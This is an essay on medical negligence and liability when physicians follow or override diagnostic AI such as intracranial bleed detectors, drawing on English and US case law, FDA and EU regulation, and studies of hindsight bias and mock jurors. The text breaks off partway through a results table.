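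Approval only allows a physician to use the system. It mainly concerns safety and technical compliance, and Berz thinks it gives a physician much less assurance than drug approval does. Endorsement by a body such as NICE adds evidence that the system works in practice and is worth its cost. A physician who relies on an endorsed system for its intended purpose is, at first sight, acting reasonably. In Berz's example, a tool for detecting brain tumours misses one, the physician doesn't investigate further, and the patient suffers irreversible harm. The physician isn't negligent merely because the patient was harmed.

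Berz would require a physician to follow a recommendation, or give a good reason for rejecting it, only under stricter conditions. The system must be approved, endorsed and meant for that kind of patient, and the physician must be able to understand in clinical terms why it produced this output. Even then, the physician can reject the output by pointing to something specific, such as a known limitation of the system or a feature of the patient. Berz says much the same about a physician who declines to use an endorsed system at all, and adds that "mere unease" is not an adequate explanation.

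Following a system's recommendation can also be negligent. A physician shouldn't rely on a system outside its intended scope or for a patient group in which it hasn't been validated. Nor should they accept an output that conflicts with the clinical signs, or with the system's own heat map, without checking it by other means. If a mistake could be fatal and the system gives no discernible reason for its output, Berz thinks the physician may have a duty to investigate further. If an examination or another test then confirms the output, the physician can rely on it, however opaque the system is.

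Berz denies that a system's better average record is enough to create a duty to follow it. The average may not hold for a particular physician and patient. Physicians can also rarely judge the data behind a system, and the law can't sensibly require them to act on something nobody can evaluate. Berz also worries about patients with rare conditions and members of minorities who are scarce in the training data. A rule based on overall accuracy could worsen care for these groups while improving it for most patients.

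### The case for a duty to follow the better system

The opposing view starts from the negligence rule that a defendant should normally take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the harm it would probably prevent. If a hospital has already paid for a system that would prevent more injuries than its physicians do alone, acting on the system's output adds little burden for the physician. On this view, a physician who overrules the system is refusing an easy precaution, and a patient harmed as a result has a strong claim.

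Professional habit is a poor answer to that claim. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that sailed into a storm without working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Peters gives evidence that doctors lag too, reporting that fifteen years after a major study showed that tight control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four diabetic patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. English judges have also used *Bolitho* to question doctors who failed to use an available diagnostic technology that could have prevented serious harm.

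Two of Berz's arguments look weaker in this light. The first compares the evidence for an AI system to that in a contraceptive pill case, where the court had to consider whether a raised risk across a population could prove what had injured particular claimants. That dispute was about causation, whereas the standard of care concerns a choice the physician makes before the outcome is known, when averages for similar patients are often the best information available. Nobody thinks a physician may ignore the 8% benefit of thrombolysis because it is an average. The second argument, that a system may not be better than a particular doctor, fits poorly with an objective standard. A physician who reads scans unusually well could fairly make this argument, but one who reads them badly still has to meet the ordinary standard.

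Interpretability is an even more doubtful condition. Heat maps and similar explanations mostly haven't helped clinicians catch wrong outputs, so it is hard to see why a duty meant to protect patients should depend on them. The condition could also create a perverse incentive, because a hospital that wanted its staff to be free to ignore a detector could buy one that sends notifications without explanations.

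Berz's other condition, endorsement, is easier to defend because a physician can't work out alone whether a system is better. That requires comparing the system with competent physicians on relevant patients, which a body like NICE can do. Endorsement can also be limited to the groups in which the system has been shown to work well, which addresses much of the concern about minorities without denying everyone else the better tool.

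Even with endorsement, the argument supports a duty to use the system more than a duty to follow it. The tug owners were at fault for sailing without a radio that could have received the forecast, not for disbelieving a forecast they had heard. A system that is more accurate overall can also be wrong in most disagreements of one kind. In the invented stroke example, the detector is usually wrong when it alone reports a bleed. Following it in that case is sensible because of the stakes, not because it is more accurate. So a court could hold a physician liable for dismissing the alert without a special rule about more accurate systems, by asking the ordinary question of whether a reasonable physician would have ignored that much risk.

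### Whether a bleed detector may rule out a bleed

A court can see from a device's intended use what the regulator agreed it was for. The table gives the intended uses of four FDA-cleared bleed detectors. The FDA published the documents for Annalise and Brainomix. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, reproduces the wording for CuraRad-ICH and Rapid ICH.

| Product | What it is for | Position on ruling out a bleed |
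|---|---|---|
| Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma | Moving suspicious scans up the reading queue | Not intended to rule out findings |
| CuraRad-ICH | Moving suspicious scans up the reading queue | Not intended to rule out a bleed |
| Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke | Notifying clinicians of a suspected bleed or blocked artery | Not a primary diagnostic device; clinicians must review the full images |
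| Rapid ICH | Notifying clinicians of a suspected bleed | Not a diagnostic device; radiologists must view the full images |

None of the four is authorised for ruling out a bleed. The Brainomix document is slightly less explicit about this, because it warns against using the product as a "rule-out device" but describes the consequences only for blocked arteries. Still, the product isn't for primary diagnosis and its users must review the whole scan, so the absence of an alert can't replace that review. More recent products of this type have similar limits. AuntMinnie's *mlHealth 360 secures FDA 510(k) for ICH triage tool* describes one with a sensitivity of 87%, so it would miss about 13 of every 100 bleeds.

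Physicians may get a different impression from the trade press. Radiology Business' *FDA greenlights intracranial hemorrhage AI* described an updated version of Rapid's product as software that "quickly detects or rules out" a bleed. A physician who had read only that might honestly believe that no notification meant the scan showed no bleed.

The small print sets other limits that could matter in court. Annalise's product is for use on patients aged 22 or over, by clinicians who are qualified to interpret head CTs as part of their job. An emergency physician who normally waits for the radiologist's report may not be one of them. Brainomix's product is not for patients who have had brain surgery in the past six weeks or a stroke in the past four weeks, or for scans with movement artefacts. The company tuned it to find blood within the brain tissue, and it is not meant to detect a bleed confined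 to the subarachnoid space around the brain.

Accuracy can also depend on how the hospital takes the scan. At the same alert setting, the Annalise detector found 91.4% of bleeds between the brain and the skull on scans with thin slices and 82.4% on scans with thicker slices. A physician who relies on the 91.4% figure in a hospital that uses thicker slices is overestimating how many of these bleeds the detector finds.

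Going beyond a device's intended use isn't automatically negligent. The FDA's clearance restricts how the company may market the device, and American physicians may lawfully use an authorised product for other purposes. Peters reports that one in five drug prescriptions is for a use the regulator hasn't approved. But most of those uses have no supporting research, and the physician who chooses one has to justify it without the regulator's approval to rely on. For a bleed detector, the physician would need evidence that the lack of a notification reliably indicates no bleed in patients like this one, despite the manufacturer's instructions to the contrary.

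### The FDA's view of urgent decisions

American law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, is the agency's current guidance on which products qualify. A product qualifies only if it does not analyse medical images or certain other signals, works from ordinary medical information, supports a professional's decision without directing it, and lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

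A bleed detector doesn't qualify for the exemption because it analyses images, so a company must comply with the rules for devices to sell one. The guidance matters more for software that works from text, such as a program that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and blood results. Many such products can avoid device regulation if they are meant for decisions that aren't urgent.

The FDA is stricter about software for urgent decisions. According to its reissued guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software for a critical, time-sensitive decision doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. The FDA also holds that automation bias increases when urgent action is needed. It gives examples of time-critical decisions but no general definition. For instance, software that predicts a patient's long-term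 risk of a heart attack or stroke may escape regulatory attention, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours will not.

Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials who presented *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* in March, give another example close to the stroke case. A program that searches a patient's medical information for signs of a stroke or sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, even if it does not analyse scans. They also explain that the agency now treats urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third. This changes little in practice. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, likewise concludes that the revised guidance is not a fundamental shift towards deregulation.

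The FDA's guidance isn't binding, and it is addressed to companies, not physicians. Using a product in a hurry doesn't in itself breach the standard of care. But both sides in a lawsuit can use the FDA's reasoning. The patient's lawyer can argue that the physician should have known how easily people over-rely on software under pressure. The physician's lawyer can answer that the FDA thinks a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a program's advice in an emergency, so the physician can't be at fault for not reviewing it. That answer is weaker if the physician relied on a text-based program sold for routine use, because the FDA may never have checked whether it is safe in an emergency.

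### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act classes medical devices that contain AI as high-risk if an outside body has to assess them before sale, which covers most diagnostic systems. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight should be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override its output. (The Act's duties take effect in stages, so the date and the type of product determine which of them already apply.)

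The ability to override a system does not create a duty, or even a reason, to override it. A physician who considers an alert, looks at the scan again and then follows the alert has exercised oversight just as much as one who rejects it. A hospital routine that makes following automatic, such as a rule that staff must give the drug whenever the software finds no bleed, would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of Article 14.

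Article 14 also does little to help a physician decide. Berz objects that the Act's transparency rules target developers and often leave out clinicians and patients. A physician may have a button to dismiss the alert but not know how often such alerts are false, which they would need to know to use the button well.

### What the patient should know

In English law, a doctor must tell the patient about a treatment's material risks and the alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person would consider it significant. This rule is associated with *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Berz applies it to AI and concludes that patients should know when a system plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, particularly if it largely replaces a professional's judgement or makes up for a lack of expertise. In Berz's view, patients don't need to understand how the system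 works.

Berz also argues that if a system is known to do worse in a group to which the patient belongs, the extra risk of a wrong diagnosis may be material, and the doctor may have to disclose it. If nobody has tested the system in that group, Berz thinks there may be nothing to disclose, because the duty covers significant risks to the patient, not abstract uncertainty. That is probably a fair reading of the law, but it awkwardly means that a hospital that tests its system and finds a weakness may have to tell patients about it, while one that never tests doesn't.

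The patient in the stroke case can't speak but may be able to understand and nod. If so, the physician should explain the choice as simply as possible. If the patient can't decide and nobody has authority to decide for them, English law requires the doctor to act in the patient's best interests, and American law generally lets physicians give urgent treatment without consent. An emergency therefore removes much of the duty to discuss the software beforehand, but the physician must still use it carefully.

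Consent wouldn't excuse a careless decision. A relative who agrees to the drug after hearing that it can cause bleeding accepts that risk only for a properly chosen treatment, so the physician still can't ignore signs that the patient is already bleeding.

### The stroke case and its mirror in court

If the AI flags a bleed that the physician doesn't see, the physician has a strong defence for withholding the drug until someone has read the scan. They are using the alert for its authorised purpose of getting a suspicious scan read sooner. Plenty of competent physicians would presumably do the same, which satisfies *Bolam*. The reasoning also satisfies *Bolitho*, because in the invented example the alert raises the risk of a bleed from 2.3% to 35.5%, and the drug could kill a patient who is bleeding. An American jury applying the restatement would probably reach the same result.

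The defence is weaker if the physician rules the drug out because of the alert and makes no effort to have the scan read. The alert does not establish a diagnosis, and the guideline emphasises speed, so needless delay is hard to excuse. If a radiologist at another hospital could have read the images in 10 minutes, a court may well ask why the physician waited 40 minutes for the one on call.

On Berz's account, the physician is probably not required to hold the drug just because the AI flagged a bleed, since a detector that sends only a notification gives no reason for its output. But the physician would still have to respond reasonably to a warning of a possibly fatal bleed. A second look at the scan takes about three minutes, and few if any responsible experts would think that too much trouble. A physician who looks again and sees the same calcium deposit in the same place on last year's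 scan can defend giving the drug. One who dismisses the alert because the software "is always going off" would need records showing that alerts like this one are nearly always false.

A physician who suspects a bleed but gives the drug because the AI reports none has a weaker defence than the probabilities alone would suggest. In the invented example, the risk of a bleed in this case is 10.4%, so treating has the better expected outcome if the harm to a patient with a bleed is four times the benefit to a patient without one. But based on the physician's suspicion alone, the risk would be 69%, since 8,000 of the 11,600 patients in whom the physician reports a bleed have one. The risk falls to 10.4% only if the AI's negative result is treated as evidence that there is no bleed, and the products above are not authorised for that use.

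An expert witness for the physician would therefore be asked whether the suspected blood was a thin rim along the skull, which a detector tuned to find blood within the brain tissue may miss. The witness would also be asked whether anyone had measured how often this detector misses such bleeds at this hospital. Without good answers, the figure of 10.4% has little support, and a court could find the decision illogical even if other physicians would have made it. The guideline also makes the decision harder to defend, because it calls for imaging to exclude a bleed before treatment, and a physician who still suspects a bleed has not excluded it.

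The physician has a better case if the product is authorised to report a scan as clear, local tests have shown that it rarely misses bleeds of this type, and the hospital has adopted it for that purpose. It also helps if the physician looked at the suspicious area again and became less sure of it. If the patient was about to run out of time for treatment, the court should take that into account, since waiting would also have put the patient at serious risk.

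For now, a physician worried about a lawsuit has reason to withhold the drug in both cases. But if a detector is good enough to bring the risk down to 10.4%, and the harm is four times the benefit, patients as a group do worse when physicians refuse to act on its negative results. To fix that, the manufacturer would have to show that the detector can safely rule out a bleed, and regulators and guideline writers would have to accept the evidence. An individual physician can't fix it by ignoring the device's instructions.

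## Whether the justification survives when the system was wrong

A physician who follows a diagnostic system often enough will eventually harm a patient because the system was wrong. Ethics and negligence law both start from the principle that we should judge a decision by what the person could have known when they made it.

*Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) is the classic medical example. In 1947, two patients were paralysed after minor operations because disinfectant had seeped into their spinal anaesthetic through invisible cracks in the glass ampoules. Doctors didn't know then that this could happen, and the patients lost their case. Lord Denning, one of the judges, said, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." By 1954 the danger was known, and a doctor who ignored it would have been negligent.

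A physician could have known what was in the device's instructions, any warnings from the hospital and their own notes, even if they did not actually know it. The same is not true of a fault that only the manufacturer had discovered.

### Four kinds of error

The cases below use the invented figures for the stroke patient, with a 10% chance of a bleed before anyone reads the scan and a 20% threshold for withholding the drug. In each case the physician follows the AI, the AI is wrong, and the patient is harmed.

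The simplest case is an ordinary false alarm. The AI flags a bleed, and the physician looks twice, sees none, holds the drug and calls the radiologist. The radiologist clears the scan, but too late for the drug to help. Holding the drug was still right, because the risk of a bleed was 35.5%. About two in three such alerts will be false, so a false alert is no evidence that the decision was bad, and the justification holds.

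Now suppose the patient is 90 and, according to the device's instructions, it wrongly flags 20% of clean scans in people over 85, who often have harmless calcium deposits in the brain. The risk of a bleed after a lone alert is then only about 10%, and the physician should have given the drug. The physician can't justify withholding it by citing the detector's general error rate, because the instructions give a different rate for patients this old.

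It matters who knew about the weakness. If the hospital had found it in an audit and never told the staff, the physician couldn't have known, and the hospital has to explain why it didn't tell them. American physicians may find it harder to claim they didn't know if the weakness affects a group that discrimination law protects. According to the American Medical Association, a federal rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms.

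The third error is a missed bleed. The physician sees and records a thin bright rim along the skull, the AI reports no bleed, and the physician gives the drug. The patient, who was bleeding, dies. If the detector finds 95% of bleeds, its average rate, the risk of a bleed in such a disagreement is 10.4%, which would permit treatment. But if it finds only half of the thin bleeds along the skull, the risk after its negative result is about 54%. The physician had recorded evidence that should have stopped them, so the justification fails unless a second look gave them a specific reason to discount the rim, such as a streak from movement that disappeared when they repeated the scan.

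In the last case, the manufacturer updated the detector the night before without telling anyone, and the new version wrongly flags 12% of clean scans instead of 4%. A lone alert now means a risk of about 15%, which is too low to justify withholding the drug. The physician withholds it anyway because they still believe the old figures, as any careful colleague would.

Strictly speaking, this physician is excused rather than justified, because the grounds they relied on were false. In an ordinary false alarm, the physician was justified and perhaps nobody did anything wrong. Excusing the physician leaves open whether someone else did wrong, and here the manufacturer clearly bears some responsibility. The hospital may too. If it scans 200 such patients a month, the number of alerts would rise from about 26 to about 41, which a hospital that counts them would probably notice, though a physician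 who sees only a handful of these patients could not.

| Cause of the error | Risk of a bleed | Is the physician justified? | Who may have to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm within the published rate | 35.5% | Yes | Perhaps nobody |
| False alarm in a group where the detector is known to be weak | 10% | No, but excused if nobody passed on the warning | The physician, or the hospital that kept the warning to itself |
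| Missed bleed that the physician had noted | 54% | No, without a good reason to discount the finding | The physician |
| False alarm after an unannounced update | 15% | No, but excused | The manufacturer, and perhaps the hospital |

### The physician was right and gave way

In all four cases, the physician had read the scan correctly. The patient's lawyer will surely argue that the physician had the right answer and abandoned it, and the physician may well feel the same.

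This objection resembles a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke raised and Gilbert Harman published in *Thought* (1973). If I know something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading, so it seems I may decide in advance to ignore all such evidence. Harman answers that new evidence can destroy knowledge, even when the evidence is misleading and the original belief is true. After reading the scan, the stroke physician could put the risk of a bleed at 2.3% and was entitled to treat. After the alert, the risk was 35.5%, and the physician was no longer entitled to treat. The alert turned out to be misleading, but the physician could not have known that before the radiologist's report.

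The lawyer's version also confuses following the system's recommendation with deferring to its judgement. A physician who withheld the drug while still thinking the scan was probably clean kept the true belief, whereas one who deferred gave it up without good grounds. Withholding the drug was still defensible, but the physician who deferred also has to correct anything they told the family about a bleed.

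The physician's error can be worse if they had good evidence that the system was wrong, but not merely because their own judgement turned out to be right. If they had recognised the flagged spot as an old calcium deposit from last year's scan, withholding the drug would have been hard to justify, even if the patient had turned out to be bleeding somewhere else. If they only had a feeling that the alert was false, that feeling doesn't become a good reason just by turning out to be correct.

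The motive matters too. If a physician had good grounds for thinking the drug was the better choice but withheld it because that seemed less likely to lead to a lawsuit, they were wrong to put their own protection above the patient's interest, whatever the scan showed.

People tend to judge decisions to follow a mistaken system too harshly, perhaps including their own. In *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy*, Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005) found that students who changed an exam answer went from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong. Yet students regretted abandoning a correct answer more than sticking with an incorrect one. A physician who remembers the one time they followed a false alert, but forgets the several times they should have followed the system and didn't, will wrongly conclude that they should defer less often. In the dermatology experiment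 by Chanda and colleagues, failing to follow the system when it was right was more than three times as common as following it when it was wrong.

### Moral luck

Two physicians could see identical scans and alerts, make the same checks and withhold the drug. If only the first physician's patient was bleeding, that decision would save the first patient's life and leave the second disabled, although nothing in the physicians' control differed.

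Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in papers published in 1976. We normally think people deserve blame only for what they can control, but we blame them more when things turn out badly. Nagel's example is a truck driver who has neglected to have the brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the driver can't stop in time, the driver will feel responsible for the death, while an equally negligent driver who meets no child will feel hardly anything.

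Both drivers in this comparison were careless, like the physician who saw the rim and gave the drug anyway, so luck can only add to a fault that already exists. Another physician might have done the same on another night and caused no harm because the rim was only an artefact. In *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002), Michael Zimmerman argues that the unlucky person is responsible for *more things* than the lucky one but isn't *more responsible*. This seems right for the physicians. Both deserve the same criticism for the decision, but only one is responsible for a death. A hospital that investigates only deaths will miss equally careless decisions that happened to do no harm.

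The physician in the ordinary false alarm is closer to another driver Williams describes, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams points out that this driver will feel something a bystander won't, which he calls *agent-regret*, and that we would think less of a driver who felt nothing. A physician who justifiably followed a false alert can reasonably feel this too. They should tell the patient or family what happened, report the false alert and make sure the patient gets whatever treatment is still possible, but neither the regret nor these steps are an admission of fault.

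Outcomes also affect our judgement for a more practical reason. We often don't know how careful someone was, and a bad result can be evidence that they weren't. The more often careful people get the same result, the weaker that evidence is. A careful physician who holds the drug after a lone alert will find the scan clean about 65% of the time, so we can infer almost nothing about their care from a clean scan.

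### Hindsight

An expert witness who opens the file already knows that the radiologist found no bleed, and *hindsight bias* would lead the expert to believe that the alert had looked false from the start. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found this bias in 1975 when he had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who knew the outcome judged it to have been more likely than the others did.

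Doctors also judge the same care more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

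It may not help much to state the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave people the risk of death from a heart operation and asked how good the decision to operate had been. They rated it higher when the patient survived than when the patient died, although the risk was the same. So a physician who proves that the risk was 35.5% may still face a court that thinks worse of the decision because the patient is disabled. (Experiments with mock jurors have measured this kind of reaction to AI cases directly.)

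A better remedy is to keep the outcome from the expert for as long as possible. The expert could first read the scan and the alert, mixed in with other cases, and write down what they would have done. Kundisch and colleagues similarly hid the source of each finding from their neuroradiologist. If most experts who don't know the outcome would have held the drug, it is hard to call the decision unreasonable.

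### Foreseeable errors

A defendant in a negligence case is liable only for harm of a foreseeable kind. Berz explains that courts apply this test to the category of error, such as a wrong diagnosis or a technical failure, so the patient doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted how the particular error came about.

A physician can't claim that a false alarm was unforeseeable, because its frequency is in the published studies. The physician has to argue instead that the risk was worth taking. Berz notes that a court may accept this argument if the system does substantial good and reasonable safeguards are in place, just as the court in the cricket ball case didn't expect the club to give up cricket.

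A defendant can more easily argue that an error was unforeseeable when that kind of error was new. Berz gives the examples of a system in early use and a fault that appears only at scale, without any earlier sign. The patient then has to show that the error belonged to a known or knowable pattern, perhaps with data on repeated failures of the same kind. After the unannounced update, foreseeability could differ between the physician and the manufacturer. The physician had no reason to expect the change, but a manufacturer that releases a more sensitive detector should expect more false alarms.

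### Whether following the system caused the harm

The patient has to show that the physician's *negligence* caused the harm, not just that following the AI did. The link between following the AI and the harm seems easy to prove, since the notes record the physician's own reading, and acting on it would have meant giving the patient the drug. But if following the AI was reasonable, there was no negligence, and causation doesn't need to be decided.

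Suppose the physician's only negligence was failing to take a second look at the scan before holding the drug. The court must then ask what a second look would have changed. If the physician would again have seen nothing, the risk would still have been well above the threshold and they could properly have held the drug anyway, so the omission made no difference. The judges decided *Bolitho* on a similar question. The hospital admitted that the doctor should have come to see the child, but she said that she wouldn't have intubated if she had, and the judges accepted that this would have been a proper decision.

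Under English law, even a patient who proves that the physician should have given the drug must still show that it would probably have prevented the harm, which means a chance above 50%. Suppose that 30 in a hundred patients recover well without the drug and 38 with it, in line with the guideline's 8% benefit. Of the 70 who do badly without it, the drug would have given eight a good recovery, or about 11%, which is below that threshold. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's negligent delay had cut a cancer patient's chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%, and the claim failed because that chance had never been above 50%.

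A stroke patient's expert witness would look for reasons why this patient's chance was better than average, or argue that the drug would at least have reduced the disability. Many American states compensate patients for the lost chance itself, but in England a negligent decision to withhold the drug may well go uncompensated. A decision to give the drug to a bleeding patient is easier to link to the harm, particularly if a second scan shows that the bleed grew after the injection. This gives a physician who is worried about lawsuits another reason to withhold the drug, unrelated to what is best for the patient.

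### Records and missing evidence

Lawyers sometimes rely on the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a court can infer negligence from the accident alone. Berz doubts it will often work when a diagnostic AI system is wrong, because even validated systems make errors, control over them is spread among developers, hospitals and clinicians, and the patient may not be able to identify what went wrong.

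Missing records are more dangerous to the defendant. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them, so the court told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Berz cites this principle alongside two modern cases. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to take required noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, nobody had a duty to keep the missing telephone log, and the court refused to draw the conclusion the patient wanted.

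Much therefore depends on whether someone had a duty to keep the record. Under Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems must monitor them and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Berz thinks such a duty greatly strengthens the case for drawing conclusions against a hospital that has no logs. But the Act as passed in 2024 applies the high-risk rules to AI in medical devices only from August 2027, so for now a patient would have to rely on other record-keeping duties.

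Six months is also too short a time to keep the log. A patient in England usually has three years to start a claim, so a hospital could meet a six-month minimum and still delete the log before anyone asks for it. The log would matter most after the unannounced update. If it records the software version, it can prove that the detector had changed. Without the log, the physician may be unable to show why they should be excused.

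A log records what the software did, but not what the physician thought. Berz wants clinicians to document how they came to accept, modify or reject an output as well as the decision itself. For the stroke patient, a useful note would contain:

- the physician's own reading of the scan, with the time, written before they opened the AI's result
- what the AI reported, including any highlighted area or confidence score
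- what the physician checked after the disagreement and what they found
- why they followed the AI, including the error rate they relied on and the cost of waiting
- whom they called, when, and how long the answer would take
- what they told the patient or family.

A note recording the decision need not take long to write, as in this example: "02:14, no blood seen on CT. 02:16, AI flags left frontal bleed. Looked again, still none, no old scan to compare. Alerts like this right about one time in three, so holding tenecteplase. Radiologist called 02:18, report expected 02:55. Wife informed." The software can add its version number automatically.

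Leaving the physician's own normal reading of the scan out of the record is dishonest and a mistake, even though the reading will look bad if the alert proves false. Without it, nobody can tell whether the physician checked the scan or simply obeyed the software. Adding reasons afterwards is also a mistake, because hindsight will have changed what the physician remembers thinking.

### The hospital

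When several parties contribute to a decision, each can blame another. Philosophers worry about a *responsibility gap*, in which an automated system causes harm and nobody had enough control over it to be held responsible. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, think the more immediate problem is that too many people could be held responsible. They describe German hospitals, where the head physician is legally responsible for the department and the management for staff and equipment, while a patient may also sue the treating physician personally. They think a gap appears only when people manage this overlap badly, much as bystanders at an accident may all wait for someone else to help.

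The unannounced update could easily produce such a gap, because the manufacturer may assume that the hospital tests new versions, and the hospital may assume that the manufacturer would mention anything important. A contract that names who must announce, test and approve each update would prevent this better than a later court case over who was responsible.

A hospital usually has to pay for the negligence of the physicians it employs. It can also be at fault itself, for instance by buying a detector without testing it locally or by keeping a known weakness from staff. If it requires staff to withhold the drug after every alert, it should be responsible for whether that rule is sound. A physician who complied in good faith has a strong defence, but a hospital rule doesn't excuse every decision. If the hospital told staff to give the drug whenever the detector found nothing, a physician who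 had seen the rim of blood would still have to speak up or refuse.

### The manufacturer

Under product liability, unlike negligence, the patient may not have to prove that anyone was careless. The EU's Directive 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product caused the injury. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

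Several of its rules could help a patient in the stroke case. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the physician contributed to the harm.

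The patient's claim still requires a defect, and an error is not in itself a defect. Nobody is entitled to expect a detector without false alarms, so an ordinary false alarm probably doesn't qualify. The missed rim may not either, if the manufacturer states in the instructions that the product doesn't detect such bleeds. The patient would have a much stronger claim if the manufacturer knew that the detector was less reliable for patients over 85 and didn't disclose it, or if an unannounced update tripled the rate of false alarms. A detector already on the market may remain under the old law, and the directive doesn't apply in England.

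American patients may find it harder to hold manufacturers liable. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts accept this reasoning, a licence term could shift responsibility from developers to physicians who have never read it.

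### What the American Medical Association wants

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework on who should bear responsibility when clinical AI fails (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). It gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when so much about the tools is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*), which typically oblige the customer to cover the vendor's losses if a patient sues.

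Bettelheim reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance. It also thinks that a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be held responsible for the harmful errors that result.

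The best argument for not holding the physician liable when the system was wrong is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the error. The AMA gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, where the physician may be unable to verify what went into the system. Suing the physician over an update they couldn't have known about would not make the next update safer. Hospitals and device makers also want to pass responsibility on. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers to monitor how the systems perform, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

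One argument against a liability shield is that careful physicians have little need for it. A physician who follows an approved system for its intended purpose, after reasonable checks, is probably not negligent under existing law. The shield would still help by sparing them a long lawsuit and the risk of a court swayed by hindsight. But it would mainly change the verdict for physicians who used the system as intended and were careless in some other way.

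The number of such physicians depends on what "as intended" means. If the bleed detectors' instructions are read strictly, neither a physician who followed an alert without looking at the scan nor the one who gave the drug despite the rim would be protected. Both might be protected if the instructions are read loosely.

A shield could also push physicians towards the AI's answer. If the law protects those who follow an alert but not those who reject it, a physician who recognises an old calcium deposit would be legally safer withholding a drug the patient needs. The AMA is aware that physicians face risks in both directions, since it asked about liability for the "use or non-use" of AI in an earlier brief on state policy. A fairer law would protect either decision if the physician had checked the output and recorded sensible reasons.

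Some physicians reject the idea that responsibility can shift away from the physician. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, one speaker said that physicians who use AI should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". The usual argument is that the threat of liability keeps people careful, though Liu and Wu's experiment on stated responsibility found only mixed support for this.

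Neither the AMA's proposals nor the EU directive would do much for the patient in the ordinary false alarm. The physician acted properly, the hospital had tested the detector, and the product worked as well as its maker had promised, so the patient, who can't use their right arm, probably has nobody to sue. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation, which pays injured patients whether or not anyone was to blame, may suit some areas of medical AI better than extending the law of negligence. It may be the only kind of claim that could succeed for this patient, and it wouldn't depend on showing that the physician had made a bad decision.

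## How mock jurors judge physicians who followed or rejected AI

In the United States, when a malpractice suit against a physician doesn't settle, a jury usually decides whether the physician was negligent. Verdicts about diagnostic AI are still too scarce to show how juries think, so researchers ask members of the public to judge invented cases. These mock jurors mostly judge physicians less harshly for following the AI's recommendation, even when it was wrong. But hardly any of the cases involve a physician like the one in the stroke case, who correctly saw no blood on the scan but withheld the drug because of a false alert.

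### The same treatment with and without the AI's support

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment based on the legal analysis by Price and colleagues. In the scenario, a physician is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose. The physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Each participant read one of the four versions and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

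Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German adults and German physicians, because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinion often decides the case.

| What the physician did | Liable, according to Price and colleagues? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
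|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice that was wrong | No | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
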